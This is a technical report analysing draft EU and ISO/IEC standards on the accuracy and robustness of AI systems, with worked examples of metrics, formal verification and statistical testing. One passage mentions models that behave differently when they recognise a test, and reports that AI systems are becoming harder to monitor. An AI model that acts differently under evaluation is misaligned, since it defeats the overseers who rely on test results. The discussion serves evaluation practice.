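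The definition of detection accuracy gives 0.5 as the typical overlap but doesn't require it. The draft leaves the choice of metric to the user because the right metric depends on the task and on what counts as success. Its guidance on each task includes typical ranges of scores, but only to help readers interpret a result.

The draft is stricter than TS 4213 on unbalanced data. Where imbalance affects a metric, users shall average the classes equally, use balanced accuracy (the mean of the rates for each class), apply weighted variants or adopt another established remedy. A camera system with the same counts as the emergency-call program could still report either a balanced accuracy of 74.5% or an F1 score, weighted by class size, of 95.6%. The draft allows both, although the weighted F1 score leaves the majority class almost as dominant as it would be without a remedy.

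The clause of draft standard prEN 18281 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1 contains no formulas and instead refers users to an edition of ISO/IEC 4213 that ISO has not yet published. Because of that reference, the clause cannot count as covering a legal requirement. The draft's contents list also has no Annex ZA. In this form, the standard could help a provider make measurements that another standard requires, but following it would not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

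CEN-CENELEC describe the resulting scores as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that do not by themselves guarantee stable performance under other conditions. CEN's catalogue entry for *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* lists 19 March 2026 as the date the draft entered enquiry and 3 March 2027 as the publication date.

### Language: ISO/IEC 23282

ISO/IEC 23282 is the equivalent document for systems that process language. SC 42 and JTC 21 are working on it together, and its scope closely matches that of prEN 18281. According to DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*, it defines evaluation methods, gives guidance on choosing and interpreting them, and sets requirements for how users implement the metrics and for the technical resources for an evaluation. No minimum score appears in the scope. DIN lists the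 German public enquiry as running from 4 September to 4 November 2026.

The German contents list, DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), has headings for accuracy, precision and recall, for metrics that count shared words, and for "learned metrics", which are trained programs. It arranges the methods by task, including language identification, translation, summarisation, question answering and source code generation. Test data and computing resources have separate headings.

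Unlike prEN 18281, which deals only with automated methods, the language draft has a section on human evaluation. The four protocols named in its headings come from speech and audio testing, where listeners rate the quality of a recording or write down which of two similar words they heard. Other headings cover criteria for quality and errors, which could also apply to written answers. The contents list has no heading for confidence intervals and no Annex ZA. It also does not show how many evaluators a provider needs or how closely they must agree, both of which determine how far a score can be trusted.

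### The planned general standard: prEN 18229-4

None of these documents covers the full set of tasks in the Commission's request. They describe how to calculate a chosen metric and give advice on choosing one. A general standard would have to require the provider to select a metric suited to the risks, justify the level, declare both and show that they are effective. JTC 21 has planned such a standard as prEN 18229-4, the fourth part of its trustworthiness series.

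Very little about the accuracy standard is public. A short abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as providing "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for accuracy of AI systems". It is meant for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

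The abstract mentions requirements but doesn't specify what kind. A fixed minimum accuracy seems unlikely in a document for all sectors, but the rules could still be strict. For example, they could require every provider to report recall and precision separately with their confidence intervals, to test on data that match the proportions expected in use, and to beat a program that always gives the most common answer. The emergency-call program would meet the last requirement by two percentage points, and its provider would have to disclose that margin.

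### Systems built on large language models

A provider might replace the call classifier with a system built on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The new system reads a transcript of the call, suggests a priority and writes a summary for the ambulance crew. The provider can score the priority as before, but the summary has no single correct wording.

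The simplest automated metrics compare the output with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE-1, which appears in the contents list of ISO/IEC 23282, counts shared words. If the reference is "patient is not breathing", the summary "patient is breathing" shares three words with it and gets an F1 score of 86%. "The man has stopped breathing" shares one word and gets 22%. The wrong summary, which could kill the patient, therefore scores much higher than the correct one. Learned metrics are meant to compare meanings, but a provider then needs evidence that they would detect a missing "not".

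In prEN 18281, CEN-CENELEC acknowledge a related difficulty with images. For tasks without a single correct answer, such as generating pictures, the draft uses metrics that compare a whole collection of outputs with a collection of real examples. These metrics can show that the generated pictures look realistic overall, but not that any particular picture is what the user asked for. That limitation matters for an ambulance crew, which depends on the particular summary it receives.

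Sometimes the reference answer is in dispute. Suppose two experienced dispatchers each label the 1,000 calls, and each marks 60 as life-threatening, but they agree on only 30 of these. They give the same label to 940 calls, or 94%, but much of that agreement is easy to reach because few calls are life-threatening. Cohen's kappa, which TS 4213 mentions as a measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Here that would be about 88.7% of calls, so kappa is (0.940 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the first dispatcher's labels served as the reference, the second dispatcher would have a recall of 50%, the same as the program. A declared recall of 50% could therefore result from a poor program or from unreliable labels.

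A provider can ask people to judge the summaries, but this is slow and expensive to repeat for every new version. Many developers use another language model as the judge. This model also makes errors, which distort the score in a predictable way. If it accepts 95% of the good summaries and 20% of the bad ones, a system whose summaries are good 90% of the time will score 87.5%, which is too low, and a system whose summaries are good only 60% of the time will score 65%, which is too high.

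If the provider knows the judge's two error rates, it can correct the score by subtracting 0.20 and dividing by 0.75. To estimate those rates, it needs people to mark a sample of the same summaries, which adds sampling error. The sample must be recent, because the rates may change if the judge or the kind of summary changes. A judge built on the same model as the system may share its mistakes and accept errors that the test should reveal. A useful measurement requirement would make providers name the judge and report how often it agrees with people on good answers and on bad ones.

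Test data that leak into the training data can also inflate measured accuracy considerably. TS 4213 forbids any overlap between the two, and a company that trains a small classifier on its own recordings can check this. A provider that builds on another company's language model usually can't, because it has no access to the training data. If 500 of the 1,000 test cases had been in the training data and the model got all of those right, its 960 correct answers would include only 460 of the 500 new cases. That is an accuracy of 92% on new cases, well below the interval of 94.6% to 97.0%. Private recordings are less likely to leak than a published benchmark, but for both, the best protection is to use test cases that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

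Fresh test cases do not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A provider could look for such a difference by monitoring the model's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works, but this may be getting harder. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the UK government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The institute is mainly concerned with agents that carry out long tasks with growing autonomy, and a model that sorts calls may have little reason to behave differently in a routine accuracy test. Still, a provider cannot assume that a capable model will handle live calls as it handled the recorded ones.

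The confidence interval covers only the chance selection of test cases, and it would shrink with a larger test even if the model behaved quite differently in use. For more direct evidence, the provider can ask dispatchers to label a random sample of live calls without seeing the program's answers, then compare the result with the declared figure. This check is possible only after the system has begun to handle real emergencies.

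## Robustness that can be proved: formal methods for neural networks

Robustness concerns how a system performs when conditions differ from those in which its accuracy was tested, and the AI Act treats it broadly. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup and fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning after it is on the market, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

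A bank's credit-scoring program, for example, must cope with a clerk who enters monthly income in the annual income field, and with a server that fails halfway through an application. The trained network is only part of the solution to the first problem and is irrelevant to the second.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks starts with a definition of robustness that looks wider still. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), defines it as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances". According to a note, the document mainly describes changes in input data, although the definition also includes hardware failure. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), does not define robustness among its own terms, and covers properties of a network that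 a user can state mathematically and then try to prove. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, describes such proofs as a way to demonstrate performance under "locally varying conditions". This is much narrower than Article 15(4), so a bank could apply Part 2 carefully and still have no plan for a failed server.

### The overview in Part 1

Part 1 is a technical report, which gives background and sets no requirements. JTC 21 adopted it unchanged in December 2023 as a European technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Its workflow starts with a robustness goal and the metrics for judging whether the system meets it. The testers then plan and run the tests, analyse and interpret the results, and decide whether the system has met the goal. If it hasn't, they go back to an earlier step, which may mean changing the tests or adding new goals.

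ISO/IEC sort the methods into three groups:

- Statistical methods run the network on chosen datasets and check whether its metrics stay within set thresholds when conditions change. The bank could add typing errors to 1,000 past applications and see how far accuracy falls.
- Formal methods prove that a property holds over a domain, meaning a defined set of possible inputs. The bank could try to prove that no error of up to 5% in an applicant's income would change the decision.
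- Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement, so another team may not be able to reproduce the result.

According to the same report, none of these methods currently assesses robustness as a whole. Each gives a partial indicator, and an evaluator has to combine them. Testers are unlikely to vary the inputs enough to guarantee anything about performance, and the mathematical approaches usually need approximations because networks have so many inputs and parameters.

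### What Part 2 asks of its users

Part 2 is a full international standard. SC 42 prepared it with JTC 21, which also opened a project to adopt it unchanged in Europe. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the catalogue entry for that project, records no step after January 2023.

The method in Part 2 has three steps. The user describes the network in an exact mathematical model, states the requirement in mathematical terms, and applies a formal method. The result is a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. ISO/IEC define four kinds of property that a requirement can concern:

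- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. The bank would want a stable decision when an income figure is slightly wrong.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change. An analysis of it can show which inputs move the score and by how much.
- Relevance is the order of the inputs by their impact on the output.
- Reachability is whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment, for example whether a robot arm can ever enter the space where its operator stands.

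The note on sensitivity contradicts the definition above it by stating that a more sensitive network is less likely to change its output when a change in the input is informative. The ballot draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), correctly described such a network as more likely to change its output.

The table of contents of Part 2 lists four families of method. A solver turns the network and the property into a set of constraints and searches for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds. Abstract interpretation passes a set of inputs through the network at once, using simple shapes that are sure to contain every possible result. Reachability analysis works out which states an agent could reach as it acts on its environment. Model checking compares the possible states of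 a formal model with a specification.

Properties can be local or global. A local property concerns inputs close to one sample. In the standard's example, the network correctly classifies a picture as a car and must also classify every rotation of it by up to 5 degrees as a car. Proving this guarantees nothing about other pictures in the dataset. A global property holds for all possible inputs. ISO/IEC note that global properties are easier to define when each input has a meaning, as in a system that warns aircraft of collisions. They are harder to define for images, because the valid values of a single pixel are hard to list.

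Part 2 sets obligations for stability. A user who wants to prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. The criterion for judging it must define at least the set of input values, the set of output values and the stability expected. This criterion must hold across the whole domain, and checking test examples alone is not enough. Clearly defined attributes, such as the size of a face in pixels, must determine the domain. This wording is stricter than that of the 2022 draft, in which the domain only "needs to be" determined this way "to be of practical use". Users who compare two networks must apply the same criterion to the same task and domain.

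This requires a user to state what must stay stable and under which changes, the two things that Tamponi and colleagues found missing from a bare requirement for robustness. But these are measurement requirements, and the clauses on stability set no minimum width for the domain. The bank could therefore prove that an error of one euro in the applicant's income would not change its decisions, and report the network as stable.

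### Local robustness in a network small enough to check by hand

Let f(x) be the decision for an input x, and let r be the largest change allowed in any single number of the input. The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ r for all i.

Suppose the bank's network has two hidden units and only two inputs, income x₁ and existing debt x₂, both on a scale from 0 to 1. ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

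h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = h₁ − h₂

The program accepts an applicant whose score is above 0. For an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.2, h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0, so the score is 0.4 and the program accepts the applicant.

With r = 0.1, income can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and debt from 0.1 to 0.3. Testing points one by one would never cover them all, so interval bounds replace each number with its lowest and highest possible values and carry both through the calculation. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is never above 0, so h₂ is always 0. The score therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.6, which proves the decision for every point in the square.

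| r | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Interval bounds on the score | True lowest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.40 to 0.00 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.20 | Proved by intervals |
| 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.78 | −0.58 to 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.78 | 0.02 | Proved only by splitting |
| 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.90 | −0.70 to 0.30 | −0.30 to 0.90 | 0.00 | False |

At r = 0.19 the lower bound is −0.16, which neither proves nor disproves robustness. The interval method combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but these require incomes of 0.41 and 0.79, and no applicant has both. Better methods use sloping lines as bounds to keep track of the inputs that h₁ and h₂ share. Replacing h₂ with the tightest straight line above it raises the lower bound to −0.07, which is still too low to prove robustness.

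Splitting the problem into two cases gives a proof. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, h₂ is 0 and the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.02. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, the score is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.22 because debt (x₂) is at most 0.39. The score is positive in both cases, so the program accepts everyone in the square.

The property is false at r = 0.25. An applicant with income 0.4 and debt 0.4 is inside the square and scores 0, so the program refuses the application. Running the program once on these values confirms the counterexample. For the original applicant, the property holds for every r below 0.2, but intervals alone can prove it only for r below 0.15.

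Splitting takes a lot of computation because each hidden unit that might or might not be zero doubles the number of cases, so thirty such units give about a billion. Practical tools first compute bounds for each case, then split further only the cases that the bounds leave undecided.

### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools, called verifiers, in an annual competition, most recently in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

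α,β-CROWN combines sloping bounds with splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, uses similar bounds without splitting and proved only 544 properties. Second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months, mostly with an AI model writing the code. It solved 3,108 problems without a single penalty for a wrong answer.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

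| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Problems | Proved | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | Safe throughout a bounded set of states | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around rewordings | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of five inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
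| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class when every pixel may change by 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same class after limited pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifying images in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after limited pixel changes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

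A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers about two thousand times smaller. Transformers are the architecture behind large language models, and the benchmark uses versions already cut to two or three layers to make proofs feasible. Another tool, ACT, reportedly proved all 200. However, the benchmark leaves out most images with known counterexamples, so it might not expose a tool that gives wrong proofs. In Part 2, ISO/IEC acknowledge problems of scale but still call formal methods applicable to all types of neural network, which is true only in principle for a language model with billions of parameters.

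No tool proved any of the road-sign properties. The overall figure of 94% does not apply to networks in general, because the proposers choose problems to suit the competition. Some leave out easy cases, and some simplify the networks.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained for this purpose on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, Ladner and colleagues report that one of these classifiers has an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design has an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A standard could set a minimum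 certified accuracy as an outcome requirement, but it would also have to fix the size of the change, because providers would otherwise choose a very small one.

An assessor also has to trust the verifier. The competition's organisers penalise wrong answers and missing counterexamples, and they recorded 94 penalties for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for the winner. In the long term, they aim to require each tool to output a checkable proof, which a notified body could then verify without relying on the tool itself.

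Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the real program rounds at every step, and two computers may round differently. In the bank's example, a lowest score of 0.02 leaves plenty of room for rounding error. If the lowest score were 0.0000001, the proof might hold for the mathematical network but fail for the software the bank runs.

### What a proof leaves open

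The verifier takes the region as given. In the bank's example, the mathematics gives no reason to choose an r of 0.1 over 0.25. At 0.25, the square includes impossible applicants with a debt of −0.05. The counterexample at that radius is an applicant whose debt equals their income, and many lenders would want the program to refuse such an applicant. The proof might therefore have failed because the region was badly chosen, even though the network's decision was sound. The clerk's mistake from the start of this section is outside all three squares, because entering a monthly figure in the annual field divides the income by twelve.

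A proof of local robustness also doesn't show that the decision at x is right. If the bank should have refused the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.2, the proof shows that the program makes the same wrong decision for everyone nearby. A program that accepts every applicant is robust at any radius. The two transformers in the competition classify only about 60% and 62% of ordinary test images correctly, so a proof that one of them gives the same answer for all nearby images is of little use without a separate check that the answer is correct.

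Distance measures often describe real changes badly. If a camera shifts enough to move a sharp edge by one pixel, a person would hardly notice, but some pixels go from black to white, which is 255 times the change of 1/255 that the transformer benchmark allows. One benchmark defines its regions by camera movement instead, but the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving machine would normally shake more than that.

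Researchers can put a second network in front of the classifier to generate realistic changes to its input. In a benchmark on handwritten digits, the second network slants the digits, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 64 of 72 properties and refuted the other eight. Such a proof covers only the images that the second network can generate, so it may not apply to real handwriting if those slanted digits differ from the ones people write.

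Text is harder still, because a word cannot be changed by a small numerical amount. For the sentence benchmark, the proposers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all versions of the sentence. The small classifier had to give the same answer throughout the box, and it failed in 662 of 1,080 cases, even though its developers had trained it to be stable in such boxes. Some of those failures may be at points that no actual sentence produces. Even where the classifier passes, the proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box or the language model that produced the numbers.

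### Where a narrow proof is worth having

Defenders of formal methods can accept all of this and reply that some systems have few inputs, each with a physical meaning and a known range. The standard example is the collision-warning networks, which take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. Engineers can state in advance what advice is wrong over whole ranges of those numbers. The first attempts to verify these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Each of the 47 counterexamples also gives engineers an exact situation to examine.

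Collins Aerospace proposed another benchmark, which uses networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. The company wants to show certification authorities that a trained network has no unintended functions. Seven tools settled all 62 of the benchmark's problems. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to civil aviation, which has its own safety law, but makers of lifts or medical devices may also use small networks that read a few sensors.

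In such a product, the manufacturer can set the region to the rated range of the sensors and use ordinary code to reject any reading outside it. A proof that covers the full range then covers every input the network will act on. Unlike testing on a sample, this leaves no doubt about untested inputs, but the manufacturer has to repeat the proof whenever it retrains the network.

Some properties that can be proved are better enforced with a hand-written rule. For example, one line of code can cap the speed of a motor. Proof is more useful when a property depends on a long series of decisions, such as whether a controller will always bring a drone back to a steady hover after a gust of wind. No single line of code can guarantee that, but verifiers can prove it by showing that a quantity similar to energy keeps falling from every starting state in a region.

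One competition benchmark contains 80 problems of this kind for a drone controller, of which α,β-CROWN proved 68 and refuted 12. In those proofs, a small neural network trained to imitate the physics of flight represents the drone. Before relying on the proofs, an assessor would need measurements of how closely that network matches the real drone.

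## Robustness that can only be sampled: statistical tests, changed conditions and attacks

A formal proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and many disturbances can't be defined that way. For example, a hospital monitor might use a trained network to read a patient's ECG (the electrical trace of the heartbeat) and sound an alarm when the rhythm becomes dangerous. On a ward, patients cough, electrodes slip and power cables interfere with the signal. Nobody can list every trace that results, but a tester can collect many of them, run the network on each and count the dangerous rhythms it misses.

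ISO/IEC 24029-3 is the draft international standard for statistical testing of robustness. ISO/IEC present statistical methods as a complement to proofs because these methods can explore a much wider range of conditions. The draft dates from 8 December 2025. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the ballot on it ran until 27 April 2026. In June, ISO/IEC listed the voting as closed and the standard as still under development. The draft has no Annex ZA, so following it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity.

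### The method of ISO/IEC 24029-3

A provider starts by describing the system's intended domain and the disturbances it should withstand. It can identify these disturbances from the top down, for example by dividing conditions on a hospital ward into patient movement, electrode faults and electrical noise. It can also work from the bottom up, by collecting failures from real use and tracing them to disturbances it had not anticipated.

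The draft covers disturbances inside and outside the domain. If the monitor is meant for adults, a noisy trace from an adult is inside the domain and a child's trace is outside it. Testing the monitor on children doesn't make it suitable for them, but hospitals can learn from the results what would happen if someone used it on a child.

ISO/IEC describe several ways to measure robustness:

- A performance-drop test runs the network on normal and on disturbed data and compares the scores. If the monitor finds 98% of dangerous rhythms in clean traces and 95% in noisy ones, the drop is three percentage points.
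- A targeted test applies one known disturbance to individual recordings and counts how many fail, for instance because the answer changes. The tester need not know the right answer, but a wrong answer that stays the same also passes.
- Statistical reliability methods estimate the probability that random disturbances of a given kind will make the network fail.
- Measures of how well the data separate into classes, or of how sharply the network's output surface curves, are recommended only for comparing networks.

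For the first three, the provider must choose a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the use and good practice, and must justify it. The system has to meet this threshold, and "shall be considered robust" in the respect tested if the measured drop, failure rate or probability is below it.

The draft also sets no sample size or confidence level. A provider with a threshold of 1% could test 20 recordings, see no failures and call the monitor robust. A monitor that misses 10% of dangerous rhythms would pass that test about 12% of the time.

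A performance drop can also mislead on its own. If noise lowers one monitor's detection rate for dangerous rhythms from 98% to 93% and another's from 60% to 59%, the second has the smaller drop but misses 41% of dangerous rhythms. A provider therefore needs to set a minimum level of performance as well as a maximum drop.

Disturbances can also occur together. The draft requires the provider to test each one separately where possible, and also to test "meaningful combinations". Ten disturbances form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all, so the provider has to decide which are meaningful.

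### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the monitor misses a dangerous rhythm with probability p, and the tester runs it on n independent recordings of such rhythms. The probability of seeing no misses at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. With no misses in 3,000 trials, the limit is just under 0.1%. A monitor with a higher failure rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

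| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. Someone who sees a failure and keeps adding trials until the figures look good again can't use these limits.

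A good monitor can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the claimed 1 in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of missing at least once in 3,000 trials. The provider can reduce that risk with a larger test that allows a few failures.

Most providers could not collect enough cases to support a claim of one in a million. A hospital that recorded ten new patients with dangerous rhythms every day would need about 820 years to reach three million.

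The reliability methods in the draft can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer runs, but only for disturbances that a computer can generate. One method divides a rare event into steps. The tester adds random noise to a recording a thousand times and keeps the tenth of cases that bring the alarm score closest to the point where the monitor goes silent. The tester then generates a thousand noises at least as harmful as the mildest of those, and again keeps the worst tenth. If it takes six rounds to silence the monitor, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, from about 6,000 runs. This estimate covers only artificial noise added to that recording, so it can't be applied to patients whose hearts the tester has never recorded. ISO/IEC also note that these methods are "not sound", meaning that they can find counterexamples but can't guarantee that none exist.

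### The limit applies only to the population sampled

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the 3,000 recordings came from only 100 patients, and the monitor either handles all of a patient's recordings or misses them all, the tester has effectively run only 100 trials. The upper limit is then about 3%, thirty times higher. Making 30 noisy copies of each of 100 recordings can cause the same problem.

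The formula also applies only if the test recordings come from the same mix of patients as the monitor will be used on. Suppose the monitor misses 0.02% of dangerous rhythms in most patients but 5% in patients with pacemakers. If pacemaker patients supply only 15 of the 3,000 recordings, the overall failure rate is about 0.045%, and the monitor has a 26% chance of missing none of them. At a heart clinic where 20% of patients have pacemakers, the failure rate is about 1%, ten times the limit that the test seemed to establish, even though the network is unchanged and the calculation was correct for the patients tested.

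Analysing the pacemaker patients separately would have shown how little the test revealed about them, because zero misses in 15 trials gives an upper limit of 18% on their miss rate.

The draft gives a similar example of a speech recognition system designed for equal numbers of men and women, which performs differently when 80% of speakers are men. The draft requires test data that represent the domain and cover as much of it as possible. Providers must also compare robustness in each part of the domain with the threshold for that part, but the draft lets them define the parts. If a provider defined pacemaker patients as one part, these rules would protect them, and showing a failure rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 recordings from those patients alone.

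### Errors in the surroundings

Article 15(4) covers errors, including those people make. For example, a nurse might swap two electrodes on a heart monitor, so that part of the trace appears upside down. ISO/IEC 24029-3 offers a test for this, in which the tester swaps the signals in existing recordings and counts how often the monitor then misses a dangerous rhythm.

The system may also achieve robustness by recognising strange inputs and handing control to a person, in which case the tester measures how well it recognises them. Suppose one trace in a thousand was recorded with swapped electrodes, and the monitor flags 99% of those and 1% of the normal ones. About ten of every eleven warnings would be false, and nurses might start to ignore them. The draft does not specify how many false warnings are acceptable.

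If the network detects a dangerous rhythm but the hospital's server fails to pass on the alarm, the patient is in as much danger as if the network had missed the rhythm. Article 15(4) covers the server failure too, but the draft has no test for it because the draft deals only with the neural network.

### Drift after deployment

A hospital might switch to electrodes that produce a slightly weaker signal, or its patients might become older over the years. Engineers call such changes in the input "drift", whether they are gradual or sudden. The network's parameters stay the same, but the original test results no longer reflect how well it performs on the inputs it now receives.

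ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires users of the standard to regularly collect data that represent current use and check the system against the thresholds from the original validation. They choose the frequency based on their risk assessment, and the draft suggests more frequent checks for high-risk applications. A provider's broader duty to monitor its products after sale falls under quality management.

This duty is hard to carry out well when there are few cases. If a ward records 30 dangerous episodes in three months and the monitor misses none, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10%. Even if drift had raised the rate from 0.1% to 5%, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no misses that quarter. The provider could combine data from many hospitals, but a serious change at one of them might then not show up in the average.

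The provider could also track the inputs. A weaker signal would show up within a day in the average height of the traces, without anyone having to label recordings. The provider would then know that something had changed, but not whether the monitor was missing more emergencies.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems change their own parameters after deployment. The monitor might adjust itself every night using the alarms that staff confirmed that day. On a ward for one common heart condition, it could get better at recognising that condition but gradually lose its ability to detect a rare rhythm it handled well when new.

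For this case, the draft sensibly requires the provider to assess the updated network on both the new and the previous distribution of data, and to keep the results. A test on recent patients alone could miss the loss, since few or none of them would have the rare rhythm.

But the provider again chooses the frequency. If it tests once a month and the network changes every night, most versions reach patients untested. Even if it tests every version, some can pass by luck. If a hundred versions each had a true failure rate of 0.1%, about five would get through a fresh test of 3,000 recordings without a miss. A provider that released only the versions with perfect scores would be choosing the lucky ones, and a standard for such systems would have to correct for this.

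### Feedback loops

A feedback loop arises when a system's outputs affect the data it later receives or learns from. Suppose 1,000 dangerous episodes occur and the monitor misses 100. Staff review only the traces that set off an alarm, so the hospital's records list the 100 missed episodes as normal. The next night's training then makes the monitor less likely to sound an alarm for similar traces.

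Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, but ISO/IEC 24029-3 has no clause on them, and the monitoring the standard requires might not reveal one. Suppose a hospital monitor detects 900 of 1,000 dangerous episodes, and the hospital's records mark only those 900 as dangerous. If the provider tests the monitor on these records, it scores 100%, although it missed one episode in ten.

To break the loop, someone has to review a random sample of the traces that caused no alarm. The 3/n rule also gives the size of that sample. If one in 10,000 of these traces contains a dangerous rhythm, reviewers need about 30,000 traces for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewing that many is a lot of work for a cardiologist, so a provider is unlikely to do it unless a standard or an authority requires it.

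Article 15(4) refers to systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. A provider that retrains its monitor once a year on the same hospital records creates the same feedback loop more slowly.

### The planned standard on robustness: prEN 18229-5

JTC 21 plans a general European standard, prEN 18229-5, that could fill these gaps. Very little about it is public. DIN's entry gives the title, "AI trustworthiness framework – Part 5: Robustness", the responsible working group and a start date of 4 August 2026. The entry has no abstract, scope or draft, so it doesn't show how the standard will treat drift, continued learning or feedback loops.

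JTC 21 had already covered robustness, together with accuracy, in a draft then numbered prEN 18229-2. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) gave 11 February 2026 as the expected start of the draft's enquiry. ETUC reported in the next edition that the working group had dealt with the last requests for changes on 28 and 30 January and was about to send the text to the Commission. The Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), described the draft's contents as "high-level horizontal requirements", meaning general ones for all sectors.

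The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to the part on transparency, although DIN still lists it under the old title. A robustness guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, cites it as a key reference in preparation, so readers who follow the reference will find the part on transparency instead of robustness. The public entries don't show how much of the earlier text on robustness will go into Part 5.

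High-level requirements may not be enough. Tamponi and colleagues propose a standard with several layers, so that the disturbances tested can reflect the system's use, data and model. For the heart monitor, the tests would include patient movement because of how it is used, electrical noise because of the data it receives, and whatever its model's design handles badly.

A standard for all sectors could still fix the statistical rules without setting a single failure rate for every product. It could require the upper confidence limit of the failure rate, rather than the measured rate, to be below the provider's threshold. The monitor tested on 20 recordings would then fail against a threshold of 1%, because its upper limit is 14%. The standard could also require separate limits for the groups most likely to differ, and a review of randomly chosen cases in which the system raised no alarm.

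### Attackers do not choose at random

Sampling limits are almost useless against deliberate manipulation. Suppose there are a hundred billion noise patterns too faint for staff to notice, and one in a million of them silences the monitor. That makes 100,000 harmful patterns, and an attacker needs only one of them. Chance interference would hardly ever produce one, and a test with three million random patterns might well find only a few or none.

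A short clause in ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes how to measure how often a system gives wrong answers when known attack methods can change the input by up to a fixed amount. A low rate shows that those methods mostly failed. Only a proof can rule out every attack, and only within the region of inputs it covers.

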